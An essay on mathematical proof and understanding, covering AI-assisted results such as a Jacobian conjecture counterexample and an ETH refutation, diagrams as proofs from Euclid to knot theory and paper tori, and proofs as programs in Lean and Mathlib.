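One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another by polynomial formulas. Suppose that, around every point, such a map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that it must then send all points to different places. On 20 July Levent Alpöge announced a map in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable, that turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

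- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends all three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). To show that it keeps nearby points apart, you calculate its Jacobian, a polynomial formed from its derivatives, and find that it equals −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified this in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

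The mathematician Terence Tao wrote the next day that the construction looked like "a massive miracle". He calculated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog *What's new*, that the Jacobian of a map like this could have about 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which have to cancel. Each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

Other people had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it for himself with less algebraic geometry and fewer steps that seem miraculous. If you multiply z − 5 by (z − 1)(z − 2), you get a cubic polynomial with roots 1, 2 and 5. Three different pairs of linear and quadratic factors give this same cubic, so you can't tell from the cubic alone which root came from the linear factor. But if you know that it was 5, and the cubic then changes slightly so that its roots are 1.01, 1.98 and 5.02, the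 linear factor's root must now be 5.02.

If the two factors have no root in common and their scale is fixed, multiplication sends nearby pairs of factors to different cubics but sends three distant pairs to the same cubic. A counterexample must have both properties. The scale has to be fixed because doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged.

The pairs of factors still form a space with too many dimensions. Tao showed that a suitable three-dimensional slice of it is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and that writing the multiplication in the new coordinates gives the original formulas, up to trivial changes. He could verify by calculation that the slice works, but said he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

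The three formulas fully specify the counterexample, but nothing in them suggests factoring a cubic. Readers explained them by finding another way to arrive at the same map, much as the windmill gave another way to arrive at Zagier's pairing. They did this quickly, which is encouraging, but they included people like Tao, who also used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations.

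Readers had more material for understanding the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because OpenAI published a full argument as well as a version checked in Lean. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c greater than 0.

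OpenAI announced a faster method on 26 October 2026. By 28 October, Fortnow had pointed readers of *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) to follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who aimed for simplicity rather than the best possible speed. He recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone who wanted to understand the proof. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. According to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), they said that the main ideas behind their constructions were their own, but that ChatGPT had been invaluable for exploring definitions and approaches.

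These specialists seem to have recovered the idea largely from text, but they also had years of experience with related problems, so it's hard to say how much of their understanding came from the page. Simplifying the proof required judgement about what to leave out, since a refutation needs only a method that beats the hypothesis, not the fastest one. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a separate refutation, is labelled "Human understanding: some parts" on the preprint site Hexagon.

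A reader can also understand something useful about a proof without checking it. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, took no position on whether the proof was correct. He used the original paper's settings to work out how large a problem must be before its algorithm does better than trying every combination, a figure the paper omits. For the version with the best bound, the problem must have at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Drawing a consequence like this would count as one kind of understanding on Avigad's account, and Fortnow might not have been able to do it with the proof he had checked line by line.

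### Asking authors to explain

A polished paper used to be reasonable evidence that its authors understood it. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, no longer rely on this. Their *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work.

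For the 2027 STOC conference, each author may appear on at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. A human author must present the work in a 20- to 30-minute video. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should cover the context, the key ideas and intuition, and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and STOC listed 1,665.

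The conference has asked for videos since 2020, as Huiberts notes in *The STOC Video* (2026), but reviewers now use them as evidence that the authors understand their work. The videos' topics resemble the questions about whole proofs that Mejía-Ramos and colleagues proposed, although a rehearsed talk is a weaker test than an exam because nobody can ask an unexpected question.

The paper must still contain every claim and proof, and authors can't use the video to fill a gap. The organisers treat justification and explanation as separate jobs, which fits Thurston's observation that mathematicians can often explain a result much faster in conversation than in print. But the rules deal mainly with the chance that the authors never had the idea, so they don't show that readers can't recover an idea from text.

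### Is a proof worth anything if nobody understands it?

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026), written by a working group and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, describes proofs as giving the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true. It suggests that mathematical organisations and research funders might require a human description of any central argument that an automated tool has found, but it doesn't claim that a proof without one is worthless. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze goes further and calls human understanding the goal of mathematical research.

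Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that producing correct proofs does not in itself contribute to mathematics. A correct proof might establish something that interests nobody. They also discuss Yehuda Rav's thought experiment in which an oracle could tell mathematicians whether any statement was true. Rav thought this would be a disaster, because mathematicians invent many of their best concepts and methods while searching for proofs.

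Defenders of machine checking argue from the need for certainty, which doesn't require anyone to find a proof illuminating. In 1998 Thomas Hales completed a proof that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. The proof relied on a large computer program, and the referees gave up after years of trying to verify it. Hales then led an eleven-year project to turn it into a formal proof. He told *New Scientist* that the referees' opinion about correctness "no longer matters", according to an essay in Boston Review. John Harrison, an engineer at Intel, argued more practically in the same debate that people need to be able to trust the mathematics behind bridges and aircraft.

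The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis supports the defenders up to a point. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, such as finding a large group of members in a network who are all connected to one another. Those arguments lost their support when the hypothesis fell, whether or not anyone understood why. But it took some understanding to see that the new method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. Fortnow explains that translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

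The mathematician Najib Idrissi's position seems the most convincing. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) accepts that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even when the proof explains nothing to him. If an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be interested, but he wouldn't consider the work done until he understood what made the answer true. By that standard, mathematicians knew on the day of the announcement that the Jacobian conjecture was false in three dimensions, but they still have work to do on the slice that Tao could verify but not explain.

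## Whether a picture can prove a theorem

The windmill picture helped readers understand a theorem that Zagier had already proved. Whether a picture can justify a theorem by itself is an older question. Discussions of it usually start with the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, which constructs an equilateral triangle on a given line segment.

Call the ends of the segment A and B. Draw a circle centred on A that passes through B, and another centred on B that passes through A. Let C be a point where the circles cross. AC equals AB because both are radii of the first circle, and BC equals AB because both are radii of the second. So all three sides of triangle ABC are equal.

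Euclid never explained why the circles of radius AB centered at A and B cross. Anyone who draws them can see that they do, and Russell, in *The Teaching of Euclid* (1902), blamed the gap on "the dangerous habit of using a figure". He wrote that "a valid proof retains its demonstrative force when no figure is drawn", and that many of Euclid's early proofs fail this test. Euclid needed to prove that some point is at distance AB from both A and B. That proof requires an axiom of continuity, which rules out gaps in lines and curves.

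Russell was right that Euclid had assumed the circles meet. They can fail to meet in a plane that contains only the points whose coordinates are ratios of whole numbers. If A is at (0, 0) and B is at (1, 0), the circles should cross at a height of √3/2, which isn't such a ratio, so they pass through each other without sharing a point. A drawing of this plane would look exactly like a drawing of the ordinary one. Russell added that the construction can also fail in elliptic space, whose geometry resembles that of a sphere. On a globe, if two cities are more than a third of the way round the world apart, no third place is that same distance from both.

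### What Euclid took from his figures

In *A formal system for Euclid's Elements*, Avigad, Dean and Mumma (2008) point out that people in different cultures read and wrote Euclidean proofs for more than two thousand years without much trouble. Geometers didn't constantly argue about which steps were allowed, as we'd expect if the rules were really so unclear.

The philosopher Kenneth Manders offered an explanation in *The Euclidean Diagram* (2008), which divides the claims in Euclid's proofs into two kinds. Exact claims, such as that two lengths are equal, become false if the pen slips slightly. Co-exact claims, such as that two circles cross or that one region contains another, stay true when the figure is slightly distorted. Manders found that Euclid read only co-exact claims off the figure and always justified exact ones in the text. In the first proposition, the circles' crossing is co-exact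 and the equality of the sides is exact. The proof would still work if the circles were as lumpy as tomatoes, an example from Brendan Larvor's *From Euclidean Geometry to knots and nets*.

A reader can't accept every co-exact feature of a drawing, though. In an example from Avigad and his co-authors, a line passes through two points, a and b, and points c and d lie on opposite sides of it. The segment from c to d crosses the line at e. In a typical drawing, e is between c and d and also between a and b. Only the first fact follows from the construction, since c and d could have been placed so that e fell outside the segment from a to b. If you rotate the page a quarter turn and relabel the points, the necessary fact and the accidental one change places. So the reader has to know how someone constructed the figure as well as how it looks.

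Avigad, Dean and Mumma turned this practice into a formal system called E. It has rules for constructing points, lines and circles, rules for diagram facts, rules for lengths, angles and areas, and rules that connect measurements with positions. One rule fills the gap that Russell complained about. Under this rule, two circles cross if one point is on the first and inside the second, and another is on the second and inside the first. In Euclid's construction, B is on the first circle and at the centre of the second, and A is on the second and at the centre of the first. So the rule applies, and the rest of the proof is almost the same as Euclid's.

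They then proved that E is sound and complete for constructions with ruler and compass, although their completeness proof leaves out areas. Soundness means that E proves only statements that hold for such constructions, and completeness means it proves all such statements that its language can express. For example, E can't prove that there are two lines dividing a 60-degree angle into three equal parts, because although those lines exist, no construction with ruler and compass produces them.

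Although E vindicates Euclid's use of diagrams, the printed figures "play no role in the formal system". In E, "the diagram" is a list of facts such as "a is on line L". *A Formal System for Euclid's Elements* suggests covering up one of Euclid's figures and redrawing it from the words, which is usually easy. But if you try to follow the proof without a figure, you will probably imagine one. This is Larkin and Simon's distinction again, since the text can contain the same information as the figure and still take more work to use.

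E is also stricter than Euclid in places. When Euclid bisects an angle, he assumes that a point he has constructed falls inside the angle, while E requires a proof that it can't fall anywhere else. Błaszczyk and Petiurenko (2022), in *On diagrams accompanying reductio ad absurdum proofs in Euclid’s Elements book I*, question Manders's distinction. They describe a geometry with straight lines and correct angles in which Euclid's parallel postulate is false. They also show that some of Euclid's proofs by contradiction include figures that nobody could construct. For instance, in a proof that two circles can't cross more than twice, the figure has to represent circles that do. Such a figure can't be a faithful picture of anything, so it must serve some other purpose in the argument.

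### How drawings mislead

A well-known false proof concludes that every triangle is isosceles, meaning that it has two equal sides. Take any triangle ABC.

1. Draw the line that halves the angle at A, and the line that crosses BC at right angles at its midpoint. Let P be the point where they meet.
2. Draw perpendiculars from P to the lines AB and AC, meeting them at E and F.
3. The triangles APE and APF have the same angles and share the side AP. So AE = AF and PE = PF.
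4. Every point on the second line in step 1 is equally far from B and C, so PB = PC. The right-angled triangles PEB and PFC therefore have equal longest sides, and since PE = PF, it follows that EB = FC.
5. AB = AE + EB, and AC = AF + FC. So AB = AC.

The first four steps are correct. The fifth assumes that E is between A and B and that F is between A and C, as they appear in a sketch with P inside the triangle.

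We can check this on graph paper. Put A at (0, 0), B at (8, 0) and C at (0, 6). P is then at (7, 7), well outside the triangle. E is at (7, 0), which is between A and B, but F is at (0, 7), one square beyond C. So AB = 7 + 1 = 8, while AC = 7 − 1 = 6.

Redrawing the sketch with P outside the triangle isn't enough, because if E and F both lie beyond the ends of their sides, you subtract lengths for both sides and AB and AC still come out equal. When AB and AC are unequal, exactly one of E and F lies beyond its side, and the false proof seems to work only because the sketch doesn't show this.

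This mistake does not refute Manders, even though it concerns a co-exact matter, namely which of three points on a line is in the middle. His account also requires the geometer to construct the figure properly, and anyone who did so for the triangle above would see that P lies outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on visual thinking, by Marcus Giaquinto, treats such mistakes as fairly rare and usually avoidable with a little care.

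Giaquinto is more worried about unwarranted generalisation, because a figure nearly always has features that aren't part of the theorem. Robin Miller's *On Proofs Without Words* (2012), a student thesis, contains a good example from calculus. Integration by parts relates two areas, and the usual picture shows them as the two parts of an L-shaped region with a rising curve between them. This picture works only if both functions are increasing. Miller drew a second picture for functions that change in opposite directions, and concluded that the two together were enough for any functions. They aren't quite enough, because a function can rise and then fall, and neither picture shows how to deal with the turn.

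Computers draw more accurately than people, but their images have limited resolution. The Mandelbrot set consists of the numbers c for which you can start at 0, repeatedly square and add c, and never get far from 0. With c = −1 you get 0, −1, 0, −1, ..., so −1 is in the set. With c = 1 you get 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, ..., so 1 is not. The set gets its famous shape when you include complex numbers, which correspond to points on a plane.

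In early images of the Mandelbrot set, published by Benoit Mandelbrot in 1980, small specks appeared to be separate from the main body. Harriss and Stange recount that the publisher "improved" one image by removing the specks, and that Mandelbrot later drew them back in by hand on the copies he gave out. In 1982, Adrien Douady and John Hubbard proved that the set is connected. The specks were real, but parts of the set too thin to show in the image joined them to the main body. A slightly blurred picture can't settle whether a shape is connected, because the connection can depend on a thread of no width.

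Proofs in words and symbols can also contain errors that go unnoticed for years. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, wrote a paper in the early 1990s that several groups studied in seminars and used in their own work. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma couldn't be saved as stated, though he could prove a weaker one that was enough for the applications. He later became a leading advocate of proof assistants. Banning figures wouldn't have prevented his mistake, but we can't judge from famous mistakes like this one whether figures or text are less reliable overall.

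### Diagrams with rules

The isosceles sketch is risky partly because nobody has set rules for using it. Some diagrams, such as string diagrams, do have rules, so a drawing works much like a line of algebra.

In the 1990s, Sun-Joo Shin turned Venn diagrams into a formal system. Overlapping circles stand for collections of things. A shaded region is empty, and a region with an X has something in it. If a line joins Xs in two different regions, something is in at least one of them.

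Suppose every multiple of 4 is even, and some number on a list is a multiple of 4. You draw three overlapping circles, for the list, the multiples of 4 and the even numbers. To record the first statement, you shade the part of the multiples-of-4 circle outside the even circle. The second statement means that something is in the overlap between the list and the multiples of 4. The even circle cuts that overlap in two, so you draw an X in each part and join them. One X is in a shaded region, where nothing can be, and a rule lets you erase it. The other is inside both the list circle and the even circle, so some number on the list is even.

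Each change to the drawing is an inference that someone could check without knowing what the circles stand for. Shin proved that the rules lead only to conclusions that follow from the premises, and that they can reach every such conclusion the diagrams can express.

Nathaniel Miller built a similar system for part of Euclid's geometry. In his version of the first proposition, the formal derivation is a sequence of drawings, each made by a permitted change to the one before. It starts with the segment, then adds one circle, the second circle, and the sides one at a time. A practical drawback is that the user has to consider every way a construction could turn out, and Avigad and colleagues note that the number of cases can grow very quickly.

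Mathematicians who study knots use rule-governed diagrams in ordinary research. A knot in this sense is a closed loop in space, and its diagram is a flat drawing with a gap in the lower strand at each crossing. In the 1920s Kurt Reidemeister proved that two diagrams represent the same knot exactly when you can turn one into the other by bending the strands, without changing the crossings, and using three moves:

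- Put a twist in a strand, or take one out.
- Slide one strand over another, which creates two crossings, or slide it back.
- Slide a strand past a place where two others cross.

With these moves, you can prove that the trefoil, the simplest real knot, can't be untied. Its usual diagram has three crossings, and the gaps divide it into three arcs. The proof depends on whether you can colour the arcs of a knot diagram, using at least two of three colours, so that the three strands meeting at each crossing are either all the same colour or all different. You can do this for the trefoil by giving each arc its own colour, because all three arcs meet at every crossing.

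None of the moves affects whether such a colouring exists. For instance, if you twist a red strand, two of the three strands at the new crossing belong to the same arc, so both are red and the third must be red too. A plain loop has only one arc, so it can't have two colours, and therefore no sequence of moves can turn the trefoil into one.

The lengths and angles in the drawing make no difference to this argument. Larvor proposes that a proof can rely on diagrams and still be rigorous if the diagrams are easy to draw, the information taken from them doesn't depend on measurement, and the inferences have a systematic relation to other mathematics. Knot diagrams meet all three conditions, and Reidemeister's theorem connects the drawings to loops in space. Larvor doesn't claim that the conditions are sufficient, and the isosceles sketch suggests that they aren't. It misled through the order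 of some points on a line, which isn't a measurement but depends on which side of the triangle is longer.

### When a picture counts as a proof

The philosopher James Robert Brown argued in 1999 that a picture by itself is sometimes a proof. He compared some pictures to telescopes, because he thought they help the mind see a general fact it couldn't see unaided. Few people go this far. Even Roger Nelsen, who edited the popular collection *Proofs Without Words*, wrote in it that its contents "are not really proofs".

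Formalists hold that a picture can suggest a theorem but cannot prove it. Gottfried Leibniz had already written that "it is not the figures which furnish the proof with geometers", and that the reasoning would stand without them. In 1934 Edmund Landau published a calculus textbook without a single diagram. The most influential opponents of pictures were Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who began in the 1930s to rebuild mathematics from axioms and published under that shared pseudonym. According to Harriss and Stange, Bourbaki explicitly rejected figures. The complaint was that a figure draws attention to what it illustrates and hides its own distortions, so its beauty makes it more dangerous.

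In *Proofs Without Words and Beyond*, Doyle, Kutler and colleagues describe a different weakness, which is that you can find a picture completely convincing without being sure which argument has convinced you. Their example is Viviani's theorem, which states that the distances from any point inside an equilateral triangle to its three sides add up to the triangle's height. The written proof joins the point to the corners to make three smaller triangles, then compares areas. One published picture instead moves small triangles around until the three distances line up along the height. Another presents a finished figure, and the reader has to work out what follows from what. They surveyed more than 80 published proofs without words and found few that determined a particular argument. Writing a proof out in sentences can separate steps that belong together, but the order of the sentences also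 helps to show which facts support which.

Giaquinto rejects the strict formalist view, stated by the logician Neil Tennant, that a proof is "a syntactic object consisting only of sentences". He argues that a formal derivation proves nothing until someone has interpreted its symbols and shown that its rules are reliable. A derivation that meets those conditions can just as well consist of drawings, as Nathaniel Miller's derivations do. This seems right, but it applies only to pictures that belong to a formal system.

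Giaquinto leaves the question open for everyday pictures, such as the square of dots for the odd numbers. If following a proof means consciously checking that the method works for every number, hardly anyone who looks at the dots is following a proof. Under a more relaxed standard, viewers would only need to be alert enough to notice if the method were going to fail for some numbers. Someone who would have concluded from the first five circle drawings that the number of regions always doubles may not meet that standard.

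Giaquinto also thinks that people can come to know a theorem by visual means without having a proof. Joining the midpoints of a square's sides makes a tilted square inside it. If the four corners are folded in, they cover the inner square exactly, so the inner square has half the area of the original. Someone who reaches this conclusion by imagining the folding may well know it's true, even if they couldn't write down an argument for it. Separating knowledge from proof in this way makes it easier to explain why the dots are so convincing.

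De Toffoli (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Mathematical Diagrams?*, argues that some diagrams in modern topology and algebra can carry inferences in a proof without making it unreliable, because they form notations. In a later talk, *How to prove things with diagrams*, De Toffoli argued that some diagrams are even essential to a proof, because a version without them would be a different proof.

The claim about notation is more convincing than the claim that some diagrams are essential. A computer can store the trefoil as a list of crossings and check the colouring rule without drawing anything. If two proofs are the same whenever they share a central idea, the computer's version is the same proof and the diagram is only convenient. De Toffoli's conclusion follows if the same proof must also take the reader through the same steps, since looking at a drawing and searching a list are different activities.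 Either way, the knot diagram justifies the theorem for a person who uses it correctly.

### An origami torus

Manders's distinction also fits some recent research. A torus is a surface shaped like a ring doughnut. If you roll a sheet of paper into a tube and try to bend the ends round to meet, the paper stretches or crumples. But you can fold a torus from flat triangles without stretching if the angles around each corner add up to 360 degrees, as they do on a flat sheet. In *Vertex-Minimal Paper Tori* (2025; journal version May 2026), Richard Schwartz proved that the fewest corners such a torus can have is eight.

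Seven corners are too few because at least one would have to be strictly inside the shape you'd get by wrapping the torus tightly, and the angles around such a corner always add up to more than 360 degrees.

Schwartz first tried to rule out a large class of eight-cornered examples as well. When this didn't work, he searched for one by computer. His program chose eight random points on a sphere, joined them in a fixed pattern and checked that the surface didn't pass through itself. It then moved the points slightly, repeatedly, to bring the angles closer to 360 degrees. Schwartz inspected the best result in slices and in plots from different sides, and a colleague, Peter Doyle, named it the "pup tent" for its appearance. The plots helped Schwartz understand the example, but he found it mainly through the numerical search.

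The computer's angles were only approximately right, no matter how many digits it produced. To prove that an exact torus existed, Schwartz fixed every coordinate except three heights. The eight corners come in four symmetrical pairs, so there are four angle totals to check, each of which must be 360 degrees. The angles of the surface's 16 triangles add up to 16 × 180 = 2880 degrees, or 8 × 360, so if three of the totals are correct, the fourth must be too. That leaves three heights to adjust and three totals to satisfy.

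The next step resembles a proof that 2 has a square root. The square of 1.4142 is slightly less than 2, and squares increase steadily near there, so some number slightly above 1.4142 must have a square of exactly 2. Schwartz bounded how the three totals change with the heights, then used a version of the inverse function theorem to show that heights very close to the computed ones make all the totals exactly 360 degrees. He also showed that such small changes don't make the surface intersect itself. Lander (2026) has since built eight-cornered versions of the square and hexagonal tori, which earlier constructions had missed, in *The two most symmetric flat tori as eight-vertex paper tori*.

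Harriss and Stange point out that this is a precise form of co-exact reasoning. The surface's not passing through itself is a co-exact fact, which survives small changes, while the angle totals are exact and need a theorem. Schwartz established even the co-exact fact by computer rather than reading it off a plot, and he did the important calculations in exact whole-number arithmetic. The proof would be harder to follow without the paper's figures, but it would still pass Russell's test.

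## How proof languages compare with programming languages

Schwartz used a program to do part of a proof, but in a proof assistant such as Lean, the whole proof is literally a program. This follows from the Curry–Howard correspondence, named after the logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard.

Programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers and pieces of text. Functions have types too, so a function that counts the letters in a word has the type "text to whole number", and the language can reject a program that gives it a number. Under the correspondence, a statement is a type, and its proofs are the things of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

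To prove "A and B implies B and A", you therefore need a function that takes a pair and returns it the other way round. In Lean it looks like this:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩
```

The first line states the theorem, with ∧ for "and". The second line is the proof, a function that takes a and b and returns b and a. A programmer could use the same function to swap the coordinates of a point. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) explains that Lean checks a proof by checking its type, as it does for any other program.

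An intermediate claim in a proof is like a piece of code that you write once and use as often as you need. Aryal calculated that some proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, would become at least 2³⁰⁰ times longer if you copied out the proof of each intermediate claim everywhere the claim is used.

The correspondence owes a lot to Brouwer's idea of mathematics as wordless construction. His student Arend Heyting wrote down rules for these constructions, in which a proof of an implication is a method for turning one proof into another. Aryal suspects that Brouwer would have been sceptical of the exercise. Brouwer's doubts about the rule that every statement is either true or false also apply to programs, because nobody can write a program that takes any statement and returns either a proof or a refutation. Lean's users get the rule from an extra axiom.

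### The odd numbers in Lean

The theorem about odd numbers needs a definition and a short proof:

```
import Mathlib

def oddSum : ℕ → ℕ
  | 0 => 0
  | k + 1 => oddSum k + (2 * k + 1)

theorem oddSum_eq_square (n : ℕ) : oddSum n = n * n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [oddSum, ih]
    ring
```

Line by line:

- `import Mathlib` loads the library.
- `def oddSum : ℕ → ℕ` introduces a function from whole numbers to whole numbers, which will give the sum of the first n odd numbers.
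- `0 => 0` sets the sum of no odd numbers to 0.
- `k + 1 => oddSum k + (2 * k + 1)` gets the next sum from the previous one by adding the next odd number.
- The `theorem` line states that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n × n.
- `induction n with` splits the proof into two cases.
- `zero => rfl` deals with n = 0. The command `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", works out both sides and finds that they are the same.
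- `succ k ih =>` starts the case of k + 1 and gives the name `ih` to the assumption that the theorem holds for k.
- `rw [oddSum, ih]` rewrites the sum using its definition, then replaces the sum of the first k odd numbers with k × k.
- `ring` proves what is left, k × k + (2k + 1) = (k + 1) × (k + 1), by ordinary algebra.

A proof by induction, read as a program, is a loop. Given the number 4, it starts with a proof for 0 and applies the inductive step four times to get a proof for 4.

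The square of dots would have helped with the last line, which proves the equation for adding a border to a k-by-k square. The proof uses a single word for this step, and that word would be the same for any other piece of algebra.

### Commands and claims

`rfl`, `rw` and `ring` are tactics, which are commands that build a proof. Lean turns them into one long program, and its final checker checks only that program. But a person who reads only the commands won't see the equation that `ring` proves, because it doesn't appear in the script.

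People who write Lean see the missing equations in a panel beside the text. *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), an introduction for programmers, shows the panel listing what remains to be proved at the cursor. In the odd-number proof, the panel would show the equation when the cursor is just before `ring` and nothing left to prove when it is just after. Without the panel, readers of a long script have to keep track of what remains to be proved in their heads, like someone following a list of chess moves without a board.

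A declarative proof avoids this by stating each intermediate claim in the text. The Polish system Mizar, begun in 1973, works this way, as does Isar, a language that Markus Wenzel designed in the late 1990s for the proof assistant Isabelle. Lean allows both styles. The second case of the odd-number proof could instead be:

```
    calc
      oddSum (k + 1) = oddSum k + (2 * k + 1) := rfl
      _ = k * k + (2 * k + 1) := by rw [ih]
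      _ = (k + 1) * (k + 1) := by ring
```

This is close to what a mathematician would write on a blackboard, with a reason after each line. It takes longer to write but may be easier to repair. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes a common fault in scripts, where an update slightly changes how one command simplifies the goal and the next command no longer fits. Mathlib has an automatic check that warns authors about this.

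Even in Mathlib, where scripts of commands are common, authors state many claims they could have left out. Aryal found that 74% of the intermediate claims in Mathlib's proofs are used only once. Such a claim doesn't shorten a proof, so it presumably helps mainly whoever is writing or reading the proof.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, wanted mathematicians to organise ordinary proofs in a similar way. In *How to Write a Proof* (1995), he proposed numbering the steps by level and giving each step its own proof one level down. The top level of a proof that 1002 is divisible by 6 would have three steps: 1002 is divisible by 2, it is divisible by 3, and so it is divisible by 6. Readers who doubted the second step could read steps 2.1 to 2.3 below it, and everyone else could skip them. The writer also lists the earlier steps that each step uses, so the text records the dependency graph.

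Lamport became interested in structured proofs after trying to expand a half-page proof from a well-known textbook for his students. He had written five pages before he realised that the proof was wrong. Few mathematicians have adopted his format, which sets out a proof as a tree of numbered steps. It makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't show which step contains the main idea.

Some proof assistants can also show pictures. In 2023 Wojciech Nawrocki, Edward Ayers and Gabriel Ebner described a system for adding diagrams to Lean's panel, including ones that a user can click to make the next step. The system draws these diagrams from the state of the proof, and the proof itself remains text. In homotopy.io, a browser-based proof assistant, the user drags parts of a string diagram, and the sequence of moves is the proof.

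In the 1990s Mateja Jamnik built DIAMOND, a program that could work with the square of dots. The user takes a particular square, say four by four, and peels off L-shaped borders until nothing is left. From a few such examples, DIAMOND produces a candidate procedure for a square of any size. This procedure, which is meant to extend the picture proof to every case, is a short recursive program much like the definition of `oddSum`. Someone still has to prove that it works for every n.

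### Thurston's warning about definitions

Thurston had spent a lot of time programming, which made him doubt that mathematics was as rigorous as people claimed. He wrote in 1994 that getting a program to work at all takes a standard of correctness "a couple of orders of magnitude higher" than mathematicians require of a proof, and that large programs still always seem to have bugs.

Much of the extra effort goes into compatibility rather than ideas. Thurston wrote that programmers spend a huge share of their time making sure that all their definitions fit together and are general enough without being clumsy. As a program grows, the right definitions change, so people often rewrite it from scratch. He expected mathematicians to face the same problem if they formalised their work. Any small piece would be manageable, but it would involve arbitrary choices, and thousands of these would have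 to agree. They would need to rewrite the old papers they relied on and spend much of their time on "international standards commissions".

Subtraction is a simple example of such a choice. On paper, 3 − 5 is −2. In Lean, if 3 and 5 are natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, because the answer must also be a natural number and subtraction is defined to stop at 0. Baanen and colleagues mention a prototype tool that warns people who may have subtracted this way by accident.

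*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. The team needed a function defined by integrals along paths in the complex plane. A paper can leave the paths unspecified because any sensible ones give the same answer, but a Lean definition has to specify them. Although nothing in the mathematics favours rectangles, the team chose paths made of horizontal and vertical segments because Mathlib contained the theorem they needed only for rectangles.

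Mathlib is the best answer so far to Thurston's concerns. Volunteers started it in 2017, and by August 2025 it had 1.9 million lines. Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026) reports that a dedicated group decides which definitions go in and how to write them, so the standards commission Thurston feared does exist, but on a smaller scale. The mathematician Emily Riehl told the magazine that the process has worked and been largely democratic, but complained that the group has to choose one option even when several would be equally good.

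He was right about the rewriting. Baanen and colleagues call changes such as generalising and reorganising "exceedingly common". When someone renames a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months but displays a warning. Mathlib used to have a single definition for a system with both an addition and an ordering that respects it. Such combined definitions made the library slower after a new version of Lean appeared, so the maintainers split them into separate parts. Changes like these affect everyone who builds on the library. When Aryal recompiled a large human-written project against a newer Mathlib, 222 of its 4,898 theorems failed.

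But Thurston overestimated how much work each user would have to do. Once a library has good definitions, people can use a theorem without studying its proof or rebuilding what it depends on. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) says its authors trust their formal proofs mainly because Mathlib's community takes care over definitions.

The bookkeeping can also lead to better mathematics. In 2020 Peter Scholze wasn't sure that a complicated proof of his was correct. A team led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz confirmed it in Lean and found a cleaner proof along the way. In *What formalized mathematics is all about*, Topaz (2024) uses an idea from software to explain how this kind of work helps people. Contributors agree on what each part of a proof must provide, so each can think about one part while Lean checks that the parts fit together.

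Mathlib still covers only some of mathematics, and according to Quanta Magazine it suits number theory better than graph theory. Other systems have their own libraries, including Mizar's, with 3.7 million lines, and Isabelle's main archive, with 4.8 million. A proof written for one system doesn't work in the others, so people have reached agreement only within each library, not across mathematics.

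### Do programmers think in code?

If proofs are programs, we might expect programmers to have the same gap between idea and text, and many say they do. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that the real product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads. He described a group that took over a compiler with its full code, extensive documentation and advice from the original developers. The new group proposed extensions that would have worked but ruined the design. The original developers saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives that fitted the existing structure. The new group hadn't recovered the theory from the text, even though the code was complete enough to run.

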